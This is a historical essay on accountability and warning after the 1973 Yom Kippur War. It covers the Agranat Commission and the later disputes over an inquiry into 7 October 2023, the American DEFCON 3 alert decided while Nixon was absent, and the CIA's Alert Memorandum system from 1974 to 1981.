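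There is a case for treating the chief of staff and the defense minister differently. A chief of staff is supposed to know what his army needs, and a minister can reasonably follow his two senior advisers when they agree. But Dayan was a former chief of staff, and in spring 1973 he had prepared for war although Zeira thought it unlikely. He knew that he could overrule the estimate. If following advice is enough to clear a minister of blame, nobody above the advisers is obliged to question it.

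Yitzhak Rabin, another former chief of staff who had just joined the cabinet, asked whether the government could send the report back, since the commission had evaded one of the main questions in its mandate. Haim Zadok, the justice minister, said it could not. He also pointed out that the commission had not absolved Meir and Dayan of ministerial responsibility, but had left that question to politicians.

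The commission's best defense was that it had no legal standard to apply. JTA's *Cabinet Ministers Studying Report by Agranat Committee* reports that the commission could not find any law or regulation on ministerial responsibility. Without one, five unelected men would have been deciding whether an elected government should fall. With the final report, according to JTA's *Segment of Agranat Committee Report Released*, the commission claimed that its sole task had been to investigate the military's conduct of the war. This later defense was weaker because the cabinet had explicitly asked about civilian decisions too, and the commission had already ruled on two ministers.

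Leaving the matter to voters also meant a long wait. Israel had held a general election on 31 December 1973, three months before the interim report, and Meir's party had lost seats but stayed in power. The next election was not until 1977.

### The protests and Meir's resignation

Motti Ashkenazi, a reserve officer, had been leading a protest outside the prime minister's office, and the report brought him more support. Many Israelis could not see why Elazar had to go if Dayan did not. People wrote to Meir urging her to dismiss Dayan, and the opposition called for an urgent debate in the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

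On 9 April Dayan asked Zadok whether parliamentary responsibility required him to resign, and offered to write the letter immediately if the answer was clear. Zadok replied the next day that it was not so simple. He said a minister answered for his ministry's failures, but the cabinet could choose to support him or suggest that he resign. It could be expected to support a minister who had carried out its policy, but not one who had been incompetent.

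The cabinet never made that choice, because Meir announced her resignation the same day, which brought down the government. She did not explain the timing. The Israel State Archives suggests she may have feared a decision that would leave her no alternative. Her ministers met on 11 April and discussed leaks and the commission's institutional proposals, but not ministerial responsibility. Rabin formed a government in June, with Shimon Peres replacing Dayan as defense minister.

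An angry public had therefore held both ministers responsible, which the commission had declined to do, but this did not establish what either had done wrong. The report may have had a more lasting effect on how Israelis understood the war. *The questions return to haunt us*, a commentary carried by Madan, blames the report for the impression that 1973 was mainly an intelligence failure, which the writer thinks later documents disprove.

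### Who was in charge of the army

The commission found that nobody had clearly defined the powers and duties of the prime minister and cabinet, the defense minister, and the chief of staff. It traced the confusion to David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, who had also served as defense minister and so had seldom needed to know in which capacity he was giving an order. The commission was sure only that the defense minister was not a "Super Chief of Staff" who directed operations. The usual way of appointing the chief of staff also had no explicit basis in law.

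The commission thought this lack of definition made it harder to assign legal responsibility, but it had still assigned a good deal to Elazar. It also praised Meir for using "the authority vested in her," although it said the law left the extent of that authority unclear.

The Knesset responded in March 1976 with *Basic Law: The Military*, one of the laws that serve Israel in place of a single constitution. The law puts the army under the authority of the cabinet as a whole and makes the defense minister responsible for it on the cabinet's behalf. The chief of staff, the army's highest commander, is subject to the cabinet's authority and subordinate to the defense minister. The cabinet appoints him on the minister's recommendation.

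The law settled the chain of command on paper but does not mention the prime minister. It would not have clarified whether Meir could settle the dispute between Dayan and Elazar over the call-up without the cabinet. It also does not require anyone to act on a warning or to explain a decision not to act.

### Rival intelligence assessments

Before the war, only Military Intelligence evaluated intelligence for the whole government, so Meir, Dayan, Elazar and the cabinet all received the same judgment. The Mossad collected reports, including Ashraf Marwan's, but passed them to Military Intelligence for assessment. The commission thought this arrangement had done serious harm. It proposed that the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry have research staffs able to reach their own conclusions, and that the prime minister have an intelligence adviser.

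The Mossad set up a research division and the Foreign Ministry strengthened its own. Military Intelligence created a small unit, known by an Aramaic phrase that means roughly "on the contrary," to argue against its prevailing view. But Military Intelligence remained by far the largest of these bodies and kept its leading role in preparing the national estimate.

It is hard to say how much the reforms helped, because a warning that leads a government to prepare may also persuade the enemy not to attack. The known surprises are discouraging. In November 1977 Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem caught Israeli intelligence off guard, and the chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, publicly suggested that it might be cover for another attack. In 2023 both Military Intelligence and the Shin Bet, the internal security service, were watching Gaza, but having two agencies did not produce disagreement on the main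 question, because both believed that Hamas did not want a major war.

### The inquiries into 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Egyptian and Syrian attack, fighters led by Hamas broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took more than 250 hostage. As after the 1973 war, officers lost their posts before politicians did. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu stayed in office, but Udasin reports in *Knesset advances bill to create Oct. 7 inquiry commission* that Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, and senior intelligence officials acknowledged blame and left.

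*Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack* (Benson, 2026) reports that the army investigated itself in detail but did not examine the decisions of political leaders. A November 2025 review of those investigations identified six failures, including the army's disregard of "Jericho Wall," a Hamas attack plan that Israeli intelligence had obtained beforehand. *بعد 3 سنوات على هجوم 7 أكتوبر* (Wattan News Agency, 2026) describes that review and a civilian commission under a retired judge, Varda Alsheikh, which blamed both Netanyahu and the security chiefs in November 2024. Her commission had no power to compel testimony or obtain secret documents.

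The state comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, did have official powers. His audit, which began in January 2024, covered political leaders as well as the army and the Shin Bet. On 31 December 2025 the High Court temporarily ordered him to stop collecting testimony and documents, according to JNS's *Israeli High Court halts State Comptroller’s Oct. 7 investigation*.

Bereaved families wanted a state commission of inquiry, the kind Agranat had led, and polls showed that most of the public did too. Netanyahu first said that an investigation should wait until the war ended, and later objected to the people who would choose the investigators. He accused Isaac Amit, the president of the Supreme Court, of bias against him, and proposed that the coalition and the opposition each pick half the members. He compared this to the American commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks. His critics called the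 proposal an attempted cover-up.

Netanyahu had reason to expect a harder inquiry than Meir's. In 2024 a state commission held him personally responsible for the 2021 stampede at Mount Meron, which killed 45 people. But Agranat chose the members of his own commission, and critics accused it of protecting politicians, so a commission appointed by a judge is not necessarily hard on a prime minister.

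Civil society groups asked the High Court to order a commission. The government argued that the law gave this power to the cabinet alone, according to The Times of Israel's *Government says High Court has no authority to force state inquiry*. At a hearing in April 2026, several justices asked whether to leave the question to voters, much as Agranat had done with ministerial responsibility, The Jerusalem Post reported. The court then called the absence of an inquiry "unacceptable" and demanded a progress report by 1 July, but did not order a commission.

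Ettinger (2026), in *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*, reports that the coalition's own bill, for a six-member committee, passed its first reading in early July. On 22 July the government told the court that the Knesset had run out of time to finish the bill before the election, and asked the judges not to intervene in a dispute between the competing parties, according to the filing quoted by Bandel (2026) in *Government tells High Court it ‘didn’t have time’ to pass October 7*.

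Netanyahu's coalition lost its majority on 27 October 2026. His main rival, Gadi Eisenkot, a former chief of staff, had promised a state commission but could not immediately form a government. Netanyahu therefore remained caretaker prime minister, and under existing law only a government can create a commission. Levaton's *Eisenkot bloc puts Oct. 7 probe on backburner* describes bereaved families' anger when Eisenkot's bloc turned to other bills first.

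On 25 November the Knesset voted 65 to 50 for a bill to establish a five-member commission. Karmel reports in *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures* that the commission would cover the period from the end of the 2014 Gaza war to January 2026, which includes Eisenkot's own years as chief of staff. The bill had to pass three more votes to become law.

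On 4 December Netanyahu publicly accepted a state commission for the first time, on condition that Eisenkot joined him in a unity government and that the two agreed on the judge who would lead the commission. Critics suspected that he would use the choice of judge to block the commission, according to The Times of Israel's *Eisenkot* (2026). Eisenkot dismissed the offer as inconsistent with what Netanyahu was saying in private. He had until 6 December to form a government, with a possible two-week extension, and Israel still had no state commission.

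## DEFCON and the American alert of October 1973

On the night of 24 October 1973, President Richard Nixon's advisers put American forces on worldwide alert because of a letter to him from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The advisers decided what the letter meant and replied in Nixon's name, and he did not see it until the next day. In Israel that month, Golda Meir had settled her generals' disagreement herself, but Nixon was not in the room when his advisers acted, and people still disagree about whether he had left the decision to them.

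### How DEFCON worked

The Pentagon devised DEFCON in 1959 to raise alert levels in a systematic and coordinated way, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, already had its own scale of three levels divided into eight conditions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Defcon 4*.

The Joint Chiefs could not simply impose an American scale on a command that included Canadians. According to a NORAD history, the Chiefs let international commands match their own conditions to the new ones. NORAD kept its regulation for the time being, used the new terms in messages to the Joint Chiefs, and sent a revised regulation for approval in January 1960. Canadian officials had reason to want a say. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) cites State Department memos from 1959 reporting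 their fear that flights by nuclear-armed American bombers might start a war.

The President or the secretary of defense could order a change of DEFCON, and the Joint Chiefs passed the order on. They could also put one command on higher alert than the others, as they did with Strategic Air Command during the Cuban crisis.

In a conference record from the Pentagon's Defense Atomic Support Agency (DASA), a speaker named Hemler said that an order to change the DEFCON level went out instantly around the world, and that more people became involved as forces moved up the scale. He also claimed that policymakers had "very definitive criteria" for deciding that a condition had been reached. The alerts of 1960 and 1973 make this hard to believe, since officials seem to have relied mostly on their own sense of how worried to be.

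Raising the alert level did not authorize anyone to attack. *Soviet invasion nuclear targets thread*, a forum repost of a National Security Archive text, describes a secret checklist that a Strategic Air Command reconnaissance wing used in the 1960s. The checklist covered the DEFCONs and, separately, the "emergency war order" messages for launching aircraft and missiles. A DEFCON change could bring a bomber crew to its aircraft, but the crew needed another order from the highest level of command to fly to a target.

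Officials first used DEFCON in May 1960. The Soviets had shot down an American U-2, and Nikita Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris in protest. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials worried that he might move against the United States or its European allies, and Thomas Gates, the defense secretary, raised the level from 4 to 3 as a "prudent" step. In the usual account, Gates was in Paris and had asked only for a quiet increase in readiness, but the Joint Chiefs turned it into a worldwide alert that the public soon noticed. If that is right, DEFCON was poorly suited to his request, because a change of level has to reach many people at once.

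### A ceasefire that did not hold

By 22 October 1973 the Israelis had recovered from the surprise attack, crossed the Suez Canal and come close to cutting off Egypt's Third Army on the east bank. Henry Kissinger had negotiated a ceasefire with the Soviets in Moscow, to take effect that evening. He then flew to Israel and told Meir that Washington would not protest violently if her troops moved "during the night while I'm flying." They advanced on a huge scale and surrounded the Third Army. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr 2003), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, quotes Kissinger's later admission that he had a "sinking feeling" he might have emboldened them.

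Brezhnev suspected that Kissinger had made a secret deal with the Israelis, and he protested to Nixon over the hotline. Sadat asked both superpowers to send troops or observers. Kissinger told Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that the United States would oppose the request.

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 24 October, Dobrynin telephoned Kissinger and dictated a letter from Brezhnev. It proposed that the Soviet Union and the United States urgently send troops to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. If the Americans would not join in, the Soviets would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally."

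Brezhnev had added that threat himself. Victor Israelyan, a former Soviet official whom Burr cites, said that nobody in the Politburo intended to send troops or expected a military reaction. Brezhnev wanted the Americans to restrain Israel. His information may also have been out of date, since the Soviets had trouble communicating with Egypt and believed heavy fighting was continuing when the Americans thought the front had gone quiet.

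### The meeting

Kissinger called together the Washington Special Action Group, the National Security Council subcommittee that handled crises. Those present included James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense; William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence; Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs; Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff; and Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's deputy. Kissinger had become secretary of state a month earlier and had remained national security adviser, so nobody else present spoke for the State Department or could run the meeting independently of him. The vice presidency was vacant because Spiro Agnew had resigned two weeks before over a financial scandal.

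The group knew that the Soviets had stopped airlifting supplies to Egypt, and took this to mean that they might be preparing the aircraft to carry soldiers, which Burr considers a misreading. Not all of them took the letter literally. William Quandt, of the National Security Council staff, thought it was a bluff and later said that "we wanted to teach him a lesson." Kissinger told a Chinese diplomat the next afternoon that Brezhnev was bluffing. Years later he said that he had not seen it as a bluff, but that it made no difference, because the United States could not run the risk.

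Kissinger's later remark helps explain why the alert appealed to officials. They could agree to raise the DEFCON without settling what Brezhnev wanted, because the alert made sense whether or not they thought the Soviets would intervene.

At 11:41 p.m., less than two hours after Dobrynin's call, Moorer ordered American commands to DEFCON 3. The group then heard that some East German units were on alert and that transport planes were preparing to fly from Budapest to Egypt. It put the 82nd Airborne Division on alert and ordered aircraft carriers toward the eastern Mediterranean. On Guam, according to Smithsonian Magazine, crews loaded B-52 bombers with nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive reports that 99.5 percent of American intercontinental missiles were on high alert, though most were ready to launch in peacetime too.

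Sergey Radchenko, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, gives another reason for the alert in a New York Times article that Daily Alert summarizes. He argues that the Americans were reacting to intelligence that a Soviet ship was carrying nuclear cargo to the region. Mosaic's *Newly Translated Documents Reveal the Extent of the Soviet Union's Escalation* (2018) repeats the argument. Burr does not mention the ship in his account of the meeting, but he was writing when nearly all the group's minutes from the war were still secret. Reports of a nuclear shipment would make the alert easier to defend, and would also have been a stronger reason to wake the President.

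The group also had to answer Brezhnev. In a letter that reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m., it rejected a joint force and warned that unilateral action would have "incalculable consequences." It offered to add a few American and Soviet noncombat personnel to the United Nations observers. The letter went out under Nixon's name, but he did not see it at the time.

### What Nixon knew

Burr writes that Nixon was overwhelmed by Watergate, the scandal that ended his presidency the following year, and took no part in that evening's policy discussions. Four days earlier he had forced out the special prosecutor investigating him, losing his attorney general and deputy attorney general in the process. On the 24th the House Judiciary Committee began impeachment proceedings.

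Writers describe Nixon's absence differently. Mosaic calls him "indisposed," while The Christian Science Monitor titled its piece *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*. By Kissinger's account, he asked Haig that evening whether to wake the President, and Haig said no. Some suspect Nixon had been drinking. Kissinger had told Scowcroft on 11 October that the President was "loaded" and could not take a call from the British prime minister, but that does not establish Nixon's condition two weeks later.

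Nixon claimed the decision as his own. At a press conference on 26 October he said that he had ordered the alert shortly after midnight, but Moorer's order had already gone out by then. His memoirs are vaguer. In a passage that the Nixon Foundation (2014) quotes, Haig tells Nixon about the message, and Nixon replies that Haig and Kissinger should meet to plan a firm reaction. Words were not enough, Nixon wrote, and "we needed action, even the shock of a military alert." The foundation credits him with raising the alert level on 25 October.

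Nixon's memoirs and Burr's account are partly compatible, because Haig could have told Nixon about the letter without Nixon reading it. They conflict over whether Nixon suggested an alert. The main evidence that he did is his own recollection, and he had good reason in 1973 and afterwards to show that he had been in charge. But even if he remembered correctly, he asked for a plan and left others to choose the alert level and write to Brezhnev. He stayed upstairs in the White House while they met.

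### Whether Nixon had delegated the decision

The advisers had a good legal case for the alert. The chain of command ran from the President through the secretary of defense, and Schlesinger was at the meeting. He could direct Moorer to raise the DEFCON, much as Gates had done in 1960. An alert can also be cancelled, and if the Soviets really had been about to fly troops to Egypt, waiting for Nixon to recover his composure could have wasted valuable hours.

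Leaving the letter to subordinates is much harder to defend. It rejected a proposal that Brezhnev had addressed to the President and threatened consequences that only a president could carry out. Nixon had given Kissinger "full authority" on 20 October, but that was for the ceasefire talks in Moscow. Kissinger had not wanted it even then, because he had hoped to gain time for the Israelis by telling Brezhnev that he needed to consult the President.

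Kissinger also had some reason to doubt that Nixon would have written the same answer. On 20 October Nixon had instructed him to seek a general agreement with Brezhnev, so that the two superpowers could make their clients accept a peace settlement. Kissinger replied that he was shocked, and ignored the instructions because he wanted to keep the Soviets out of the negotiations. Four days later Brezhnev proposed that the two countries enforce the ceasefire together. Nixon would probably have refused, since joining the Soviets in diplomatic pressure is very different from letting their army into Egypt. But he was more interested in working with Brezhnev than Kissinger was, and his advisers should have asked him.

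They had time to ask Nixon, since Moorer gave his order nearly two hours after the letter arrived and the reply took another six hours. Haig could have woken Nixon at any point in the night if he thought the president was fit to decide.

If Haig thought Nixon was not fit, the advisers had a constitutional problem they could not solve. The Twenty-fifth Amendment lets a vice president and a majority of the cabinet transfer power from a president who cannot do his job, but there was no vice president in office. The advisers could then either ask a man they did not trust to make the decision, or make it themselves and say that he had. According to Moorer's notes, Kissinger argued that the Soviets were taking advantage because they thought the United States had no functional president. If so, Nixon's weakness was both a reason for the alert and the reason he was absent from the meeting.

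Burr concludes that Kissinger had become the key American decision-maker during the war. That seems right, but Kissinger had taken on the President's power without taking on his responsibility. Nixon told the public that he had ordered the alert. Mosaic describes a joint decision by Kissinger, Haig and other officials, while the National Security Archive, in a note on Kissinger's telephone calls, writes that Kissinger put the forces on alert himself. The alert was probably within Schlesinger's authority. The group's reply to Brezhnev needed Nixon's approval, and there is no good evidence that he gave it before the letter was sent.

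### How Moscow read the alert

Kissinger expected to keep the DEFCON change secret, but Dobrynin heard about it on the radio before Scowcroft telephoned him. In his *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (Dobrynin, 1973), he told Moscow that American bases and nuclear forces were moving to a first, lower stage of readiness. He thought the White House was creating a drama to distract people from Israel's conduct and from Watergate, and that it would later claim to have stopped the Soviet Union. He suggested that Moscow publicly ask for an explanation under the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Brezhnev had signed that June.

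Dobrynin also telephoned Kissinger to complain. Kissinger played down the military measures and said they had been taken mainly for domestic reasons. Burr calls this misleading, and it must have confirmed what Dobrynin already believed. An alert level can show an adversary that forces are more ready, but somebody has to explain why, and Kissinger's explanation undermined the warning he had meant to send.

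The Politburo decided not to respond with an alert of its own. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the main effect of the American alert was a one-day delay to Brezhnev's speech at a large peace congress in Moscow. In his reply to Nixon, which Dobrynin copied into the *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (Dobrynin, 1973), Brezhnev disputed the claim that Israel had stopped firing and said he had sent 70 observers to Cairo. He did not mention the alert. Kissinger was clearly pleased and said he had hoped for such a reaction but had not been completely sure of it.

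He could reasonably feel that the alert had worked, because the Soviets had threatened to send troops and then sent 70 observers. But if Israelyan was right, the Soviets had not planned to send troops. The alert may still have discouraged them from changing their minds, though Brezhnev wrote on 26 October that it had surprised him and would not intimidate them.

The outcome alone does not show what the Soviets intended, and the group had made little effort to find out. At another meeting on 25 October, Schlesinger pointed out that the Soviets might be genuinely worried about the Third Army and might even suspect the Americans of encouraging Israel. Kissinger had encouraged Israel three days earlier, so he was in a good position to understand that suspicion. If the advisers had started from this possibility on the night of the 24th, they might have pressed the Israelis harder, as well as or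 instead of raising the alert.

At about 11 p.m. on 26 October, Kissinger warned the Israeli ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, that Israel would not be allowed to destroy the Third Army. He demanded an answer by eight the next morning on whether Israel would let nonmilitary supplies through. At 6:20 a.m., Israel accepted an Egyptian proposal for supplies and direct talks. This dealt with Brezhnev's original complaint without requiring any bombers.

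### What the allies heard

The alert included American forces in Europe, stationed in countries whose governments had taken no part in the decision. Kissinger cabled Donald Rumsfeld, the American ambassador to NATO, about the alert only after the reply to Brezhnev had gone to the Soviet embassy. The cable did not specifically mention the change of DEFCON. In it, Kissinger asked Rumsfeld to brief the allies on the alert measures in complete confidence, but news of the alert was soon on the radio.

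On 26 October the allies' ambassadors to NATO complained at two sessions that Rumsfeld called "somewhat tense." In the cables Burr published, Rumsfeld reported that most of them were embarrassed to know so little about the talks with Moscow and felt irrelevant because they had heard of the alert more than seven hours late. The French ambassador was the angriest. Rumsfeld sympathized and recommended addressing their complaints soon.

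The usual defense, that consulting more than a dozen governments would have been too slow, holds only for the time before 11:41 p.m. The Americans spent most of the next six hours writing a letter that also concerned Europe's safety, and they could have told the allies then. Kissinger's own explanation had more to do with trust. He told the French ambassador in Washington that "perhaps we should have told you," but that the Europeans had behaved like "hostile powers" during the war. Several of them depended on Arab oil and had not wanted the United States to use their bases to supply Israel.

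Berndt von Staden, the West German ambassador, suggested to Kissinger that the allies' policies would diverge less if Washington informed them sooner. Kissinger said this was perhaps so, unless their underlying philosophies differed.

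## The Alert Memorandum, 1974–1981

William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, was present when Nixon's advisers raised the alert level during the October 1973 war. A year later he was trying to repair the American warning system, which had given no clear warning of the Arab attack that started the war. In the CIA memorandum *Intelligence Warning* (23 October 1974), he complained that analysts could usually show after an event that they had forecast it in one way or another, but had generally accepted no responsibility to warn. Officials received a mass of reports and had to work out which ones mattered. Colby's remedy was the Alert Memorandum, a short paper to alert senior officials explicitly when something abroad needed their attention.

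### The Watch Committee's weekly answer

Until then, the Watch Committee had been the only body responsible for giving explicit warnings. (Colby dated the committee to 1954, while Grabo counted from its first meetings in 1950.) Its charter covered imminent military attack on the United States or its allies. Such attacks were rarely likely, so its weekly report was nearly always negative. Colby thought the roughly one thousand reports issued over twenty years had been of little or no value to policymakers. The committee had loosened its criteria to cover the fighting in Vietnam, but it still gave no explicit warning of many political, economic and technological developments that officials needed to know about.

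This criticism was a little harsh. A government that fears a surprise attack benefits from hearing that none is coming, and the committee was hardly to blame for a quiet week. But its readers had little reason to study a report that almost never changed.

Colby replaced the committee with a small staff that would watch for military action by the Soviet Union and other communist states. If Syria attacked Israel again, this staff would look for signs that Soviet forces were getting involved, but it would not be responsible for warning of the Syrian attack. That warning would come in an Alert Memorandum.

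### How a memorandum was made

Colby proposed the Alert Memorandum on 28 August 1974 to the United States Intelligence Board, where the heads of the intelligence agencies met. An article in the National Security Agency's journal *Cryptologic Spectrum* (1981) quotes his assurance that it would need no new "mechanism, personnel, or funds." The board endorsed the proposal two weeks later. Colby issued three memoranda before the board approved formal procedures in January 1975.

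Any intelligence agency could propose an alert memorandum. The National Intelligence Officer for the region or subject, one of the senior analysts who worked across agencies for the Director, drafted it and could ask any agency for help. He then cleared the draft with his counterparts in the other agencies. If time was short, the Director could let him consult fewer of them or skip this step, and the memorandum had to state how widely he had consulted. An agency that disagreed about what the facts implied could have its view included. The Director then issued the memorandum on behalf of all the agencies.

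According to the *Cryptologic Spectrum* article, in practice the proposal always came from the Director's own officers, and agencies rarely dissented. The article describes a memorandum as setting out specific facts from all sources and what they might mean for American interests, then assessing how well the agencies could follow the situation and listing what they were doing to learn more. It was supposed to warn of what might happen without predicting that it would.

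Colby addressed the memorandum to the members of the Washington Special Action Group, the crisis committee he had sat with in 1973. They could order a response or propose one to the President, and were a much narrower readership than the Watch Committee's. Colby observed that a warning implies that something may happen that "requires a U.S. response," but his procedure ended when the memorandum was delivered, and the group did not have to meet about it or reply.

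### Warning before the decision

Colby's best argument was that governments differ in when they decide on war. Some decide well in advance, as Hitler did before invading Poland and as Egypt and Syria did in 1973. Others decide at the last moment, as Colby thought the Soviet Union had done before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Turkey had done before invading Cyprus in the summer of 1974. In such cases, force is at first one of several serious options. The government builds up its troops to keep that option open, perhaps in secret, and may not decide to use them until just before it attacks.

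Until an adversary decides to attack, even good spies cannot find evidence of a firm intention to do so, and an analyst who waits for proof of the decision will wait too long. Colby therefore wanted a formal warning when an adversary first began to consider war a serious practical option. He expected that news of any final decision would often reach Washington through telephone calls and urgent cables, too late for a coordinated paper.

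A Director of Central Intelligence directive, which Colby signed in February 1975, formally defined strategic warning as the earliest possible warning that the Soviet Union, its Warsaw Pact allies, China or North Korea "is considering" military action beyond its borders.

An early warning gives policymakers a chance to influence the other side's decision before it is made, but it is also much harder to act on. Under Colby's rule, a correct memorandum might often be followed by no war, and officials who had received several of these would struggle to tell them from false alarms.

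### The record, and a gap of two years

The Directors of Central Intelligence issued about 24 Alert Memoranda between September 1974 and August 1976, an average of about one a month. The *Cryptologic Spectrum* article gives the average as two a month, but even without the eight months in which it reports none, the average is only about one and a half.

The next memorandum did not appear until 29 November 1978. According to the article, the agencies suspended the practice after the 1976 election brought in a new administration. But the previous memorandum dated from early August 1976, three months before the vote, so the practice may already have been fading under President Gerald Ford.

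The gap covered most of the revolution in Iran, a close American ally. A House subcommittee report on how American intelligence followed the Shah's fall, reprinted by the Center for Israel Education, describes what the government's daily intelligence publications carried. One reported growing unrest in January 1978. By May another was warning that the Shah and his opponents had little room for compromise. In September both reported that he had imposed martial law. The information was in print, as it had been when Colby complained four years earlier, but nobody had issued an Alert Memorandum to make officials notice it.

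In August 1978 the House intelligence committee published a study of warning and urged the Director, Stansfield Turner, to appoint someone to lead the work. Turner soon named Richard Lehman, who had written the CIA's review of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, as the first National Intelligence Officer for Warning. Lehman revived the Alert Memorandum that November, and Turner's directive of May 1979 gave his position a formal basis. The House subcommittee thought the new procedures promising but said that creating the post did not meet all its concerns.

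The new officer could go straight to the President when time was short, a right that Colby's 1975 directive had already given to a special assistant for strategic warning. The assistant's post was dormant by 1978. It had covered only the communist states, a limit that the Director of Central Intelligence dropped in 1979.

The agencies issued about 23 more memoranda between November 1978 and the article's publication in the winter of 1981, again about one a month. The article calls many of them remarkably accurate but does not count successes and failures. Its author ran the office that managed the National Security Agency's operations center, which handled the memoranda for that agency, so he was partly judging his colleagues' work.

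### Afghanistan, August to October 1979

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was a hard test for the revived system. Communists had seized power in Kabul in April 1978, and by the summer of 1979 their leaders, Noor Mohammed Taraki and Hafizullah Amin, had lost much of the countryside to rebels. The Soviet Union had sent them weapons and about 2,500 military advisers. American analysts disagreed about whether it would also send combat troops.

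Douglas MacEachin, who directed the staff that Colby had created, asked for an Alert Memorandum on 10 August. In *Soviet Options in Afghanistan*, MacEachin (1979) admitted that he had no concrete evidence that the Soviets had decided to send combat troops or were preparing to. He thought they would probably send a limited force to hold Kabul rather than abandon the government, and that they would then be drawn into a larger war. He wrote that if the agencies waited for conclusive evidence, the first troops might be landing before anyone could report it. He wanted an Alert Memorandum specifically because it would show that the agencies meant to "warn", not just report.

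This applied Colby's argument about timing to a real case, and the officer for warning agreed with it, but other analysts did not. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on that month's intelligence reports describes a CIA paper of 20 August that reported few signs that the Soviets were attached enough to leftist rule in Afghanistan to undertake a full-scale operation. The more alarmed analysts also made mistakes. One of MacEachin's staff calculated that Taraki's government would collapse by the end of August, but it did not.

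Turner sent the memorandum to President Jimmy Carter and other senior officials on 14 September, five weeks after the request. It warned that Soviet leaders "may be on the threshold of a decision" to commit their own forces, but added that they would probably do so in small steps. On the same day, Amin survived an attempt on his life and overthrew Taraki. Soon two airborne divisions far from the border and other forces close to it appeared to be preparing to move.

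The memorandum, the coup and the troop movements together prompted a response. On 19 September the State Department publicly repeated its opposition to any intervention, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told Carter that an invasion was becoming more likely. Officials from several agencies met the next day to look at plans. The CIA's *A Review of Intelligence Performance in Afghanistan* (1984) adds that Turner urged Brzezinski to have a presidential committee discuss how the United States should react.

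Brzezinski also asked Turner for a fuller assessment, which arrived on 28 September and was much more reassuring. According to MacEachin's 2001 history for the CIA, *Predicting the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan*, the assessment concluded that Moscow would rather abandon the Afghan communists than accept the consequences of a large invasion. No agency dissented. The Soviet units returned to their bases in early October, and officials had less reason to keep planning.

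The September memorandum was a strategic warning of the kind Colby wanted, because it described an option that Soviet leaders were keeping open. Soviet documents suggest it was not a false alarm. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership, had discussed sending troops as early as March. It decided against this for the time being but let the defense minister prepare the divisions he would need. The leaders approved the invasion only in December, after Amin had held power for nearly three months. Applied strictly, Colby's rule would have called for a warning in March, when the Politburo was about to decide against sending troops.

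On 29 October, *USSR-Afghanistan* (MacEachin, 1979) reported that the Soviets now seemed able to move a larger force with less notice than the September papers had assumed. A week later, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran took up much of Washington's attention.

### The second memorandum

In early December, American intelligence found new Soviet battalions at Bagram air base, north of Kabul. On 11 December the officer for warning called senior analysts together and asked whether the Soviets had "crossed a line." Most thought the troops were there to protect Soviet personnel. A few pointed out that one battalion had brought antiaircraft guns. The rebels had no aircraft, so the guns made sense only if the Soviets expected trouble from the air force of the Afghan government, which they were supposedly helping.

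Turner ordered a second Alert Memorandum on 15 December, but the analysts spent four days disagreeing. Most expected gradual reinforcement of the Afghan army. A few expected at least 30,000 Soviet troops to take control of the country soon. The deadlock ended on 19 December, when intelligence revealed large stocks of fuel near the border crossings and a train unloading bridging equipment.

The text they agreed on, the CIA's *Alert Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1979), says that further Soviet reinforcement is "likely soon" and that preparations for a much more substantial one "may also be under way." It also says that the pace of deployment does not suggest an urgent response to a crisis. One agency added a footnote stressing how determined the Soviets were to keep a friendly government in Kabul. Neither the footnote nor the main text said that a full invasion might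 be imminent. Dissent in these memoranda may be rare partly because analysts who disagreed settled on wording that both sides could accept.

The most direct warnings came by telephone. According to MacEachin, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the head of the National Security Agency, called Brzezinski and the defense secretary, Harold Brown, on 22 December and told them there was "no doubt" that a major intervention would begin within 72 hours. He called again on the 24th to say it would begin within fifteen hours. The Soviet airlift started that night. On the 25th Turner's analysts reported that the Soviets had apparently finished preparing and might already be moving in force. MacEachin calls this report an Alert Memorandum, while the CIA's 1984 review calls it a Spot Commentary, a more routine format.

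Soviet troops killed Amin on 27 December and installed another communist, Babrak Karmal. Two more divisions were crossing the border by the next day.

### Who received the warning, and what they did

Senior officials almost certainly received the December warning. The distribution list includes the President, the Vice President, the secretaries of state and defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Brzezinski. The list was an improvement on the missing records of 1941, although it showed only who was sent the memorandum.

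Several of these people had also heard the main points from Turner in person, at a White House meeting on 17 December called mainly to discuss Iran. He said that the Soviets had decided to keep a friendly government in power, by force if necessary, and that their build-up was steady rather than rushed. The officials agreed to explore with Britain and Pakistan whether to give the rebels more money, weapons and communications equipment. They also decided to spread more propaganda about the Soviet role but to keep their protests to Moscow private, because they saw no benefit in going public yet. The State Department had already asked the Soviets for an explanation and been rebuffed. Four days after the meeting, the administration gave the press details of the build-up after all.

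Most of this response was under way before the memorandum went out. It was meant to make a long Soviet involvement expensive, which suited the gradual reinforcement that most analysts expected. It could not have stopped an invasion within days, and it is not obvious what could have. The United States had no forces nearby that it was prepared to use, and an arms control treaty awaiting Senate approval gave it only limited leverage over Moscow. A National Security Council staff member later said the invasion was "a spectator sport" by the time the memorandum arrived.

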